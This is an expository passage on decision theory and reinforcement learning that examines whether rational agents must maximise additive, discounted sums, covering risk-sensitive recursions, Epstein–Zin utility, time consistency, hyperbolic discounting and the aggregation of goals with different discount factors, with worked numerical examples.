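Pollak (1967), in *Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions*, identified the preference assumption behind this indifference. He considered pairs of lottery tickets, each of which gives one consumption path if a fair coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. If both tickets give the same consumption x on some date when the coin lands heads, his strong additivity axiom requires that the preference between them not depend on x. A person satisfies the axiom if and only if their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a sum of functions, one for each date.

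The axiom implies indifference between the two contracts. Let x be the first day's payment on heads, so one contract pays (x, 10) or (0, 0) and the other pays (x, 0) or (0, 10). If x is 0, both contracts give an even chance of (0, 10) and (0, 0), so they are equally good. By the axiom, they are still equally good when x is 10.

Pollak's weak additivity axiom applies only when the amount on the given date is the same in all four paths, whichever ticket the person chooses and however the coin lands. The argument about the contracts then fails, because x is paid only on heads. Under the weak axiom, utility must still be either a sum of one function per date or an exponential function of such a sum.

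### Whether people ignore correlation

Several experiments suggest that many people are not indifferent to correlation between outcomes at different dates. Andersen and Harrison found that their subjects disliked positive correlation between payments, and concluded that additive utility does not represent those preferences. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, also found widespread violations of indifference to correlation and strong evidence of aversion to it.

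Rohde and Yu wanted a measure that did not depend on a particular formula for utility. They asked subjects what sure immediate payment they valued as much as a lottery that paid out at two dates, and varied whether the two outcomes were always the same, always opposite or independent. They did not have subjects compare the versions side by side, because this can exaggerate an effect. On average, subjects valued opposite outcomes most and identical outcomes least, but 29–46% were neutral, depending on the measure, and 21–31% preferred more correlation.

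For most subjects, the dislike of positive correlation differed in strength from the liking for negative correlation. Expected utility does not allow this, even if utility is not additive over time. Two independent coin tosses match half the time and differ half the time, so the independent lottery is an even mixture of the positively and negatively correlated lotteries, and its expected utility must be halfway between theirs. Dropping additivity while keeping the independence axiom would therefore not be enough to describe these subjects, although some of the differences may be noise.

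The experiments pay people in money, which they can save. Someone who expects to pool the two payments has a reason to prefer the contract with the certain total, even if their utility is additive in what they eventually consume. This weakens the case against additive utility of consumption, but not the case against scoring each payment separately and adding the scores.

### Utilities of the total that keep the recursion

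The simplest way to let correlation matter is to apply a curved utility function u to the total reward and maximise its expectation. In general, the agent then has to keep a running total. It can do without one only if its ranking of future gambles is the same whatever amount c it has already earned. As functions of the future reward x, u(c + x) and u(x) must then represent the same preferences over gambles, so they can differ only in zero point and unit. If u(0) = 0, this gives

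u(c + x) = u(c) + b(c)u(x), with b(c) > 0.

Exchanging c and x does not change the left-hand side, so u(c) + b(c)u(x) = u(x) + b(x)u(c). For nonzero amounts, we can rearrange this as

(b(c) − 1)/u(c) = (b(x) − 1)/u(x).

Both sides must equal a constant k. If k = 0, then b is always 1 and u(c + x) = u(c) + u(x), so a continuous u is linear. Otherwise b(x) = 1 + ku(x), and substituting this into the first equation gives b(c + x) = b(c)b(x). The same equation made discounting exponential in continuous time, so b is exponential, and therefore u is too.

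A risk-averse agent of this kind maximises the expectation of −e^{−λG}, where G is its total reward and λ > 0 measures its risk aversion. The recursion works because the exponential of a sum is a product:

e^{−λ(r + G′)} = e^{−λr} · e^{−λG′}.

Past rewards multiply the utility of every option by the same positive factor, so they do not affect the choice. Let V_n(s) be the best certainty equivalent the agent can achieve from s in n steps, meaning the sure amount it values as much as its uncertain total. Then

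V_n(s) = max_a { r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^{−λV_{n−1}(s′)} }.

With λ = 0.1, an even chance of 20 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of

−10 ln(½e^{−2} + ½) ≈ 5.7.

The agent therefore values the contract with identical payments at 5.7 and the one with opposite payments at 10.

The agent can forget its past earnings because they have no effect on its attitude to risk. An agent that has already earned 1,000 is exactly as reluctant to gamble for 20 as one that has earned nothing. This is a strong assumption about people, who might well take such a gamble more readily once they are rich.

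Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that there are no other exceptions in a much wider class of objectives for undiscounted totals over a finite horizon. The class includes any objective that assigns a number to the whole probability distribution of the total and is continuous in the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Their planning procedure works backwards, keeping in each state the action whose distribution of future rewards scores best. It finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process only if the objective ranks distributions in the same way as the expectation or an exponential utility, which may be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

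Although the procedure in the theorem stores complete distributions of future rewards, it can exactly optimise only those objectives for which one number per state is enough. Reinforcement learning programs that learn such distributions often perform well, which Marthe and colleagues attribute to other benefits, such as more stable learning.

The proof derives two necessary properties. The first is a version of the independence axiom, and expected utilities are the only continuous objectives that satisfy it. The second, translation, requires that adding a fixed amount to every outcome never reverse a ranking. Among expected utilities, only those with linear or exponential utility functions satisfy it, as above.

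An objective can lack either property. The expected square root of the total satisfies independence but not translation. When the total so far is 0, a sure 9 is better than an even chance of 25 or 0, with a value of 3 against 2.5. When the total so far is 100, the gamble is better, with a value of about 10.59 against 10.44.

The average of the worst half of outcomes, a case of the risk measure called conditional value at risk, satisfies translation but not independence. Suppose a coin flip either pays 100 and ends the process, or leads to a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Once the agent reaches the choice, the sure 4 is better, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 0. Before the coin is flipped, planning to gamble is better, because the worst half of all outcomes is then 0 and 10, which average 5, compared with 4 for the sure amount. An agent working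 backwards would choose the 4, which is the worse plan when judged from the start.

The theorem concerns procedures that must work in every process, so another objective may cause no conflict in a particular process. Marthe and colleagues also show that, when evaluating a given policy, one can approximate many other measures by storing a limited number of quantiles. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with a coin-toss reward at each step and 1,000 stored quantiles. The error in the distribution grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, consistent with their theory, and was about half the theoretical limit.

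### Discounting changes the agent's risk aversion

If the return is r + γG′, the exponential still splits into two factors:

e^{−λ(r + γG′)} = e^{−λr} · e^{−(γλ)G′}.

But the agent now evaluates G′ with a risk aversion of γλ instead of λ, and after t steps its risk aversion is γ^tλ. Discounting makes later gambles smaller in the starting date's units, and an agent with exponential utility is less averse to a gamble when its stakes are smaller.

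An agent with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 can choose between a sure 7 and an even chance of 20 or 0. If it faces the choice now, the gamble is worth 5.7, so it takes the 7. If it faces the same choice one step later, the gamble amounts to 10 or 0 in today's units, which is worth about 3.8 today, or 7.6 in the later step's units, so it takes the gamble. The state and the options are the same at both dates, so a stationary policy must choose wrongly at one of them.

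The agent plans from the start to take the 7 now and gamble later, so it does not change its mind. If it reset its risk aversion to 0.1 at each date, it would plan to gamble tomorrow but take the 7 when tomorrow came.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this means for planning. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the agent can choose optimally from the current state and date alone, but that the best rule may change with the date. Jaquette had shown in 1976 that some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps. However, the number of steps depends on features of the problem that are usually unknown. The Bellman equation is also harder to solve, because the values at risk aversion λ depend on those at γλ, which depend on those at γ²λ, and so on without end.

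Thoppe and colleagues therefore study a recursion that Evan Porteus proposed in 1975, which keeps the risk aversion fixed:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^{−λγV(s′)} }.

The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has a unique solution and a stationary policy is optimal for the objective that the recursion defines. But this objective is not the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. The two are related by an inequality. Since raising a positive number to a power γ below 1 is a concave operation,

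E[e^{−λγG}] ≤ (E[e^{−λG}])^γ.

Applying this at every step shows that Porteus's recursion gives an upper bound on the expected exponential loss E[e^{−λG}] of any stationary policy. The recursion selects the stationary policy with the lowest bound, which may not have the lowest expected loss. Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that learn from observed transitions, without a model of the process, and converge to the solution of the fixed recursion.

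In their example, an agent can stay safe and receive a reward of 0, or take a risk and receive 1 with a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 in every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the bad state is worth −100. An agent that maximises expected return takes the risk, which is worth 0.92, compared with 0.83 for staying safe for one more step. With a λ of about 0.11, Porteus's recursion gives the risky action a value of about −47.6, so the agent always stays safe. Under the exponential utility of the discounted return, the agent should also stay safe at first, but its risk aversion shrinks by a tenth in each step. After about 38 steps, it is low enough for the agent to take the risk whenever it can. Porteus's policy is more cautious about the distant future than this objective calls for.

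### One curve for two attitudes

An expected sum also forces the agent to treat variation over time like variation due to chance. Suppose the reward for consuming c in a year is −1/c. An even chance of consuming 10 or 40 then has an expected reward of −0.0625, the same as a sure 16. Without discounting, consuming 10 this year and 40 next year for certain gives a total of −0.125, the same as consuming 16 in both years, because the sum weights the two years equally, just as the expectation weights the two outcomes.

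Economists describe these attitudes with two numbers. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person avoids gambles over a percentage of their consumption, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how readily they move consumption to dates when it is cheaper. Under expected utility, each is always the reciprocal of the other (Meissner and Pfeiffer, 2017). In the example, they are 2 and 1/2. The model therefore cannot represent a person who strongly dislikes gambles but does not mind their consumption varying from year to year.

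Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separate the two attitudes by starting from a recursion. A common form is

U = [(1 − γ)c^p + γM^p]^{1/p}, with M = (E[U′^d])^{1/d}.

The formula for U combines present consumption c with M, the certainty equivalent of future utility U′. It is called a CES aggregator because its elasticity of substitution is constant, at 1/(1 − p). Relative risk aversion is 1 − d. If p = d, then U^p = (1 − γ)c^p + γE[U′^p], so U^p is again an expected discounted sum.

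Take p = ½ and d = −1, with equal weights for two years. An even chance of consuming 10 or 40 in both years is still worth a constant 16. But consuming 10 in one year and 40 in the other is now worth

(½√10 + ½√40)² = 22.5.

This also changes the attitude to correlation. Suppose a coin toss before the first year decides between (40, 40) and (10, 10) in one gamble, and between (40, 10) and (10, 40) in another. The first is worth 16 and the second 22.5. With p = d = −1, both would be worth 16, because an additive objective must value the two gambles equally.

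### When uncertainty resolves

The value the recursion assigns to a gamble now depends on when the person learns the outcome. Suppose she consumes 10 this year, and a coin flip determines whether she consumes 10 or 40 next year. She cannot change either amount, so learning the result early has no practical use.

If the coin is tossed next year, she values next year's gamble at 16 and combines this with this year's 10, which gives a constant equivalent of 12.8. If the coin is tossed before she consumes anything, she faces an even chance of the path (10, 10), which is worth 10, and the path (10, 40), which is worth 22.5, and she values that gamble at 13.8. She would give up about 7% of her consumption in both years to have the coin tossed early.

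Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, had already given axioms for such preferences. No single utility function on streams of payoffs can represent them, because it would give the same score to early and late tosses with the same probabilities. Their recursion has the form

U = W(c, E[U′]),

where W increases with the expected utility of the future. With a late toss, the person applies W to the average of the possible futures. With an early toss, she averages the results of applying W to each future. Early resolution is therefore better if W is convex in the future's utility, and late resolution is better if W is concave. If W is linear in it, as in Epstein's 1983 derivation, timing does not matter and the recursion reduces to expected utility. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended dynamic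 programming to this criterion for finite horizons.

Whether this is a defect depends on the size of the implied payments for early information. Duffie and Epstein (1992) considered it acceptable in exchange for separating the two attitudes, since the resulting models also fit asset-return data better. Later work is less favourable. As Kubler, Selden and Wei report in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (2026), Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki calculated that consumers in one widely used financial model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk early, even though they could not use the information. In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer, about 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing. The payments subjects were willing to make were negatively correlated with those the Epstein–Zin formula predicted from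 their other choices.

According to Kubler and colleagues, standard models cannot combine time consistency, a full separation of the two attitudes, and indifference to timing unless the available options are restricted. The expected discounted sum lacks the separation, and Epstein–Zin utility lacks indifference to timing.

A third model, which Selden and Stux published in 1978, replaces the gamble at each date with its certainty equivalent and then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. Like the expected sum, it is indifferent to correlation. But it is not time-consistent. An agent that uses it may revise its plans, because it first calculates each date's certainty equivalent over all possible developments and later over only those that remain possible.

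Kubler and colleagues identify a case in which all three properties hold. Suppose a consumer with constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of substitution divides wealth between consumption and investments. Plans in the Selden–Stux model are time-consistent if and only if the best portfolio's certainty equivalent return is the same in every situation that can arise at a given date. Identically distributed returns satisfy this condition. In that case, the model also gives the same consumption and investments as Epstein–Zin utility, so one cannot tell from those choices which of the two describes the consumer.

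When the condition fails, the welfare loss from inconsistency may still be small. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues estimate a loss of about 1% for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5. The simulations use a simple two-state process for returns, so the loss could differ in richer models.

### Solving recursive objectives

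The contraction argument for discounted sums does not generally cover the CES aggregator, but Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, prove that its Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and that a stationary policy is optimal under standard continuity conditions. They assume that each period's utility lies between two positive bounds. Their main result uses the exponential certainty equivalent with the same risk aversion at every step, as in Porteus's recursion, and they extend it to the Epstein–Zin form. The main result covers negative values of p, which matter in practice because typical estimates lie between −1 and −0.25 (elasticities between 0.5 and 0.8).

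In place of contraction, their proof of uniqueness uses what happens when one scales down the future. Let T be the Bellman operator. If one multiplies all future values by a factor k < 1, then Tv falls by a smaller proportion, because present utility does not shrink with the future. So T(kv) ≥ ψ(k)Tv for some ψ(k) greater than k. Now suppose that v and w both solve the equation, and let k be the largest number for which v ≥ kw in every state. If k were below 1, then

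v = Tv ≥ T(kw) ≥ ψ(k)Tw = ψ(k)w,

so a number larger than k would also work, which is a contradiction. Hence v ≥ w, and exchanging the two solutions shows that they are equal.

These objectives still depend only on the future. If habits or other past experiences affect a person's attitude to risk, the state must include a summary of the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest adequate state for finite-horizon problems from the person's preferences. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any common further step. No recursive representation of the same preferences can use a coarser summary. A Bellman equation holds on this state if the available choices also depend only on it.

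This condition can distinguish between histories that lead to the same choices. The earlier traveller prefers the concert to the cinema after either drive, but the state must still include her tiredness after the gorge, because it makes both worth less. Haskell's derivation, like Pitis's, requires comparisons between different pasts, which the traveller's choices alone may not reveal.

### Tracking a running stock

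*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes a version of the running total called the stock, which follows the rule

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_t)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the units of the current date. With γ = 0.5, an initial stock of 0, and rewards of 4 and then 6, the stock becomes 8 and then 28. In the units of the starting date, 28 is 0.25 × 28 = 7, which equals the discounted return, 4 + 0.5 × 6. If G_t is the discounted return still to come at date t, the initial stock plus the total discounted return equals γ^t(c_t + G_t) at every date t.

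The agent can then evaluate c_t + G_t in the same way at every date, provided that multiplying all outcomes by γ does not reverse its preferences. This condition holds if the agent minimises the expected distance of the final amount from zero, or the expected shortfall below zero. With a suitable initial stock, minimising the expected shortfall also yields policies that maximise conditional value at risk. The condition fails for exponential utility, as the choice between 7 and the gamble on 20 or 0 showed. An agent with exponential utility does not need the stock when there is no discounting, but with discounting the stock is not enough and the agent has to know the date.

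The method stores a distribution of future returns for each pair of state and stock. It also requires a second condition, a form of independence. For finite horizons, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to work. Without discounting, every expected utility meets both conditions, as do some objectives that are not expected utilities.

Even with discounting, a policy that looks one step ahead can fail in an endless problem if the objective is discontinuous. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and earn nothing, and its objective is the probability that its return is positive. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent eventually collects the reward, so the policy may wait forever. The proof excludes such cases by requiring that the objective change at most in proportion to the change in the return distribution.

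In an experiment with the video game Pong, the researchers used the initial stock to set a learning program's target score. For example, a program whose goal is to bring the sum of stock and return to zero will aim for a return of 5 if its stock starts at −5. The program combined the stock with a neural network that learns quantiles of the return. After one training run, the same network could achieve various requested scores within a range, whereas a program trained to maximise its expected score would try to win by as much as possible.

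## Whether rationality requires an additive objective

An agent can have good practical reasons to maximise a sum, such as being able to plan with less computation, but these reasons don't by themselves make it irrational to maximise something else. The stronger claim is that an agent with any other kind of objective makes a mistake by its own standards. This claim is normative, so how people actually choose neither proves nor refutes it. Its most common defence is that an agent without an additive objective will not stick to its plans.

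### Keeping to a plan

Suppose an agent divides a reward by 1 + d if it arrives d days from now, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Today it prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 is 7.5. It also prefers 15 on day 11 to 10 on day 10, because 15/12 = 1.25 is more than 10/11 ≈ 0.91. But when day 10 comes, the choice is between 10 now and 15 tomorrow, so the agent takes the 10. It abandons its plan even though its objective is a weighted sum at every moment and nothing unexpected has happened.

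Time consistency does not require additivity either. Suppose an agent always judges whole trajectories, including the past part, by the same expected utility. If it could improve its plan after some history with positive probability, a plan that included the improvement would have been better from the start. So the agent never has a reason to abandon an optimal plan, whatever the form of its utility. The drug developer who cares only about the best compound is time-consistent as long as she remembers the best one so far.

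Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to weights that depend on delay rather than calendar date, and proved that an agent with such weights keeps to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. His main example is a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. Suppose the stock is 11 units for three days and each day's score is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. With weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is to consume 6, 3 and 2. On the second day, 5 units remain and the weights for the last two days are now 1 and 1/2, so the person consumes 3.33 instead of 3. With weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and a stock of 7, the plan is 4, 2 and 1, and on the second day the best division of the remaining 3 is still 2 and 1.

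Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of an agent's preferences between dated payments:

- Stationarity: on any given day, delaying both payments equally does not change their ranking.
- Time invariance: the ranking of two payments depends on how far away they are, not on the day the agent is asked.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever the agent is asked.

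Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose a time-consistent and time-invariant agent, asked today, prefers 15 on day 11 to 10 on day 10. By time consistency, it still prefers the 15 when asked on day 10. By time invariance, it must then also prefer 15 tomorrow to 10 today when asked today, as stationarity requires.

The hyperbolic agent has only time invariance. If it instead always gave day t the weight 1/(1 + t), whatever the current day, it would have only time consistency. An agent that applies a discount factor of 0.9 per day to the whole future when it chooses before day 10, and 0.5 per day when it chooses from day 10 on, has only stationarity.

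The argument from consistency to geometric weights therefore needs time invariance as a further premise, and it is hard to see why rationality should forbid preferences that depend on the date or the agent's age. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In his example, a person's preference about wine on day 10 violates stationarity, but their later self shares it. Any fixed list of weights for calendar dates meets the condition for consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved. They also show that if an agent is slightly inconsistent, in that its successive lists of weights differ little in total, its later changes of plan lose little value by its original standard. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore cannot cause a large loss.

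It is also unclear whether a time-inconsistent agent is irrational. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" about a conflict between present and future preferences, as long as the person takes it into account. Such a person can commit in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best of the plans they would actually carry out.

Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, mention the smoker who always plans to quit tomorrow. Suppose that quitting costs 10 that day, each further day of smoking costs 6 the following day, and the smoker has the hyperbolic weights above. Quitting now costs 10, quitting tomorrow costs 5 + 3 = 8, and quitting the day after costs about 8.33. The smoker therefore prefers to quit tomorrow, and will again prefer to wait a day when tomorrow comes. A smoker who does not foresee this will wait until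 the deadline, if there is one.

A smoker who does foresee it can reason backwards. On the deadline, he will quit. One, two, three or four days earlier, waiting for the deadline costs 8, 8.33, 9 or 9.7, all less than 10, so he will wait. Five days earlier, waiting would cost 10.37, so he will quit then. The pattern repeats every five days, so he quits at once if the deadline is 30 or 35 days away but waits four days if it is 34 days away. Jin and Yang note that this standard solution can behave erratically as the horizon grows, and propose a different definition that behaves more regularly. Foresight prevents endless delay here, but there is no agreed theory of what an inconsistent agent should do when time is continuous or has no end.

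Another objection to inconsistency is that others can exploit it. If the hyperbolic agent owns a claim to 10 on day 10, it will pay a small fee today to exchange it for 15 on day 11. On day 10 it will pay another fee to reverse the exchange, leaving it with what it started with, minus two fees. But an agent that foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, and an agent that never revises its plan will refuse the second. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* makes the latter point about "Dutch books", sets of trades that guarantee a loss. The threat of exploitation is a reason to follow through on plans, but not to prefer a sum to any other objective that the agent holds fixed.

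### Whether the past should count

An agent with a fixed but non-additive utility stays consistent by letting its past affect its choices. Many people consider this a mistake in itself, because nobody can change the past. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, for example, seems confused. Even if they are right, their objection supports only memorylessness, not additivity. The traveller tired by the gorge has memoryless preferences that no sum represents.

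A well-known argument by the economist Peter Hammond connects indifference to the past with expected utility. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, he assumes that only consequences matter, so two decision trees that offer the same consequences must lead to the same results. He also assumes that a rule for choosing must select the same options at a choice point as it would if the rest of the tree from there were a separate problem. Together, these premises lead to expected utility.

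The Allais paradox seems to show that anyone who violates the independence axiom will be inconsistent over time. Suppose that a person has a 66% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between a sure $2400 and a 33/34 chance of $2500. At the start, the options are a 34% chance of $2400 and a 33% chance of $2500. Many people prefer the second, so they plan to gamble. But if they reach the choice and treat it as a new problem, many will prefer the certain $2400 and abandon their plan.

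Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that such people should treat the choice as a new problem. He argues that a risk they have already faced is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. When they choose, they should therefore use their original ranking of the whole gambles, including the 66% chance of nothing that they have survived. They then gamble as planned, although they would take the sure $2400 if they were offered the same choice without the earlier risk. Similarly, the fish that the diner who wants variety ate at lunch still affects what she should choose for dinner.

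This answers the charge of inconsistency and so removes the threat of exploitation. It does not show that it is reasonable for the past to influence the agent's choices in any particular way, since a gambler could defend chasing losses with the same argument. The agent also loses the computational advantage of ignoring its past, because it has to keep track of the risks it has faced.

Hammond's framework can accommodate many of the same choices. If regret or sunk costs ought to affect a decision, one has to include them in the consequences. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives a similar example of someone who cares about what another player would have done at points the game never reaches. If the consequences include these hypothetical actions, that person counts as a consequentialist. But if consequences may include anything, the requirement that only consequences matter rules out nothing,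 just as enlarging the state can make any objective additive.

Indifference to the past is therefore a substantive requirement only if there are independent grounds for deciding what belongs in the description of the present. One possible criterion, though probably too strict, is whether the past has left a trace. A large lunch would count because the diner is still full, but the price of a cinema ticket would not, because having paid it does not improve the film. The criterion would also exclude a promise made yesterday if no trace of it remained, yet the promise still seems to be a reason to act today.

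### How little a Bellman equation proves

Since some enlarged state always makes the objective additive, one might say that every rational agent maximises a sum. Even without enlarging the state, an agent's behaviour is easy to describe this way. In 2019 Pitis proved that if an agent satisfies his axioms and has an optimal stationary policy, some ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor has the same optimal policy and optimal values. He calls this process the optimizing MDP.

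The construction takes one line. Let U*(s) be the agent's utility when it acts optimally from state s, and U*(s, a) its utility when it first takes action a and then acts optimally. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define the reward as

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Adding γE[U*(s′)] to both sides gives U*(s, a) again, so U* satisfies the Bellman equation for these rewards, and the agent's best actions stay the same.

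No fixed discount factor fits all the preferences of the walker on the cliff, but this construction fits the best walks. With γ = 0.9, the walker gets a reward of 10 for each step on the low path, −10 for jumping from the middle path to the low one, and −2 for jumping from the high path to the middle one. The best walks from the low, middle and high paths then have the correct values of 100, 80 and 70. These rewards still put the two worst walks in the wrong order. Pitis points out that such errors matter because an agent may never find its optimal policy and then has to choose among worse ones.

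The theorem holds for every γ below 1, so one cannot infer an agent's discount factor from its optimal behaviour in a single environment. With γ = 0, each action's reward equals its entire value, and an agent that ignores the future behaves as well as one that plans.

One can even start from an arbitrary function V and define

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

For any value function V, some choice of rewards makes the Bellman equation hold and every action optimal in every state. Suppose someone claims that the good machine from the earlier example is worth 3 and the worn one 50. With γ = 0.9, these values are correct if running the good machine earns −20.85, running the worn one earns 5, and replacing the worn one earns 47.3. Satisfying a Bellman equation therefore doesn't show whether the agent's values are reasonable.

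Requiring an additive objective rules out more if the rewards are restricted. Suppose only the final state counts, so all earlier rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. The value of a state must then equal the highest expected value of the next state that any available action gives. An agent that values its present state at 5, but has an action that is certain to lead to a state it values at 7, has made a mistake. In other problems, one can require rewards to match something measurable, such as money.

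Another useful restriction is that the same rewards must explain the agent's choices when the dynamics change. The γ = 0 version of the cliff walk fails this test. It assigns a reward of 70 to jumping off the high path. The low path was the reason for jumping, but the reward is still 70 after a fence closes that path. Describing an agent as maximising a sum is informative if it predicts choices like these correctly, but then the evidence for the description is its correct predictions, not the existence of the sum.

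### Combining goals with different discount factors

Even if each of an agent's goals is a discounted sum, their combination may not have a single discount factor. An equal mix of the factors 0.9 and 0.5 gives the weights 1, 0.7 and 0.53, which no single factor produces, like the uncertain chance of survival in the section on time. Similarly, *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a society of individuals with constant but different discount rates may have a collective rate that is not constant, and that its plans may then be inconsistent.

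Hyperbolic discounting itself is a mixture of this kind. *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes* (2022) gives a general formula, of which the simplest case is

1/(1 + t) = ∫₀^∞ e^{−rt} e^{−r} dr.

The agent from the beginning of this section thus discounts like a large committee in which each member has a constant discount rate r, and the share of members at each rate falls exponentially as r rises. The committee is time-inconsistent if it votes again every day, even though every member is time-consistent.

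Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. An agent either works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
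| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each goal and the combined objective satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. He also assumes Pareto indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two options that are equally good for every goal. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂, plus a constant.

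Now compare two continuations that follow the same action. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in their value for the two goals, measured after the action. Measured before it, the differences are γ₁Δ₁ and γ₂Δ₂, so the combined difference is

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

If the combined objective has its own recursion with a factor γ, this must also equal γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). For two continuations that are equally good for the second goal, Δ₂ = 0, so γ = γ₁. For two that are equally good for the first goal, γ = γ₂. Both can hold only if the goals have the same discount factor.

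The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on the history. After each step, it multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent carries out its plan. This adds only one number per goal to the state.

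The agent with the uncertain chance of survival makes the same adjustment. After one step, it gives the higher chance a probability of 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, which is also work's share of the total weight after one day. It changes its weights because it has learned something, so it stays consistent without a special rule. The procrastinator learns nothing from a day of play and has to adopt the new weights as a policy.

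In this example, each goal's contribution is still a sum over days, and so is the total. But the agent cannot combine a single discount factor with a reward that depends only on the original state and action. So the theorem is evidence against a common form of additive objective, not against additivity itself.

Consistency also has a drawback here. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work, so the agent will in effect never play again because of how it weighed the two goals on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against strict dynamic consistency over long periods, since later generations should not have to carry out the preferences of earlier ones. As a compromise, he suggests that the agent mix a share η of the inherited weights with fresh weights at each step. In one test, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps towards enjoying a single day of play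 in every ten. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's standard, this plan is worth 3.105, close to the best possible 3.2.

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal analyse the same conflict in terms of Halevy's three properties. If individuals discount differently, a society's preferences cannot be stationary, but they can be time-consistent if they are allowed not to be time-invariant. The history-dependent weights produce preferences of this kind, because they depend on how long ago the agent started. According to Millner and Heal, if individuals are discounted utilitarians, their choices give no guidance on whether a society should keep time consistency or time invariance.

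### Whether rationality rules out discounting

Pure time preference means caring less about the future merely because it is later. Some philosophers and economists consider it irrational, and most of their arguments are ethical. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, argues instead that it conflicts with rational choice under uncertainty.

Traeger starts with an agent that values a trajectory by a discounted sum when there is no uncertainty, but is averse to risk about that sum. It prefers a trajectory with a guaranteed total to a coin toss between a better and a worse one with the same average total. Traeger then adds two requirements. Risk stationarity means that the agent ranks gambles the same way tomorrow as today. Timing indifference means that it does not care when it learns information it cannot use.

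The two models with exponential utility from the section on risk show why these requirements conflict. An agent that applies exponential utility to the discounted total is indifferent to timing, but its risk aversion falls from λ to γλ after one step, so it violates risk stationarity. Porteus's recursion keeps λ fixed but violates timing indifference. Suppose an agent uses this recursion with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and a coin toss decides whether it gets 20 or 0 tomorrow. If the coin is tossed tomorrow, the gamble will be worth 5.7 then, which is worth 2.8 today. If the coin is tossed today, the gamble is an even chance of 10 or 0 in today's units, which is worth 3.8. The agent would therefore give up almost 1 today to have the coin tossed a day early, even though it can do nothing with the result.

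Both requirements hold only if γ = 1 or if the agent is not averse to risk about the total. Traeger concludes that a rational, risk-averse agent does not discount for time as such. This agent maximises the expected exponential utility of an undiscounted sum, so the argument counts against both the discounting in the standard objective and its use of an expected sum.

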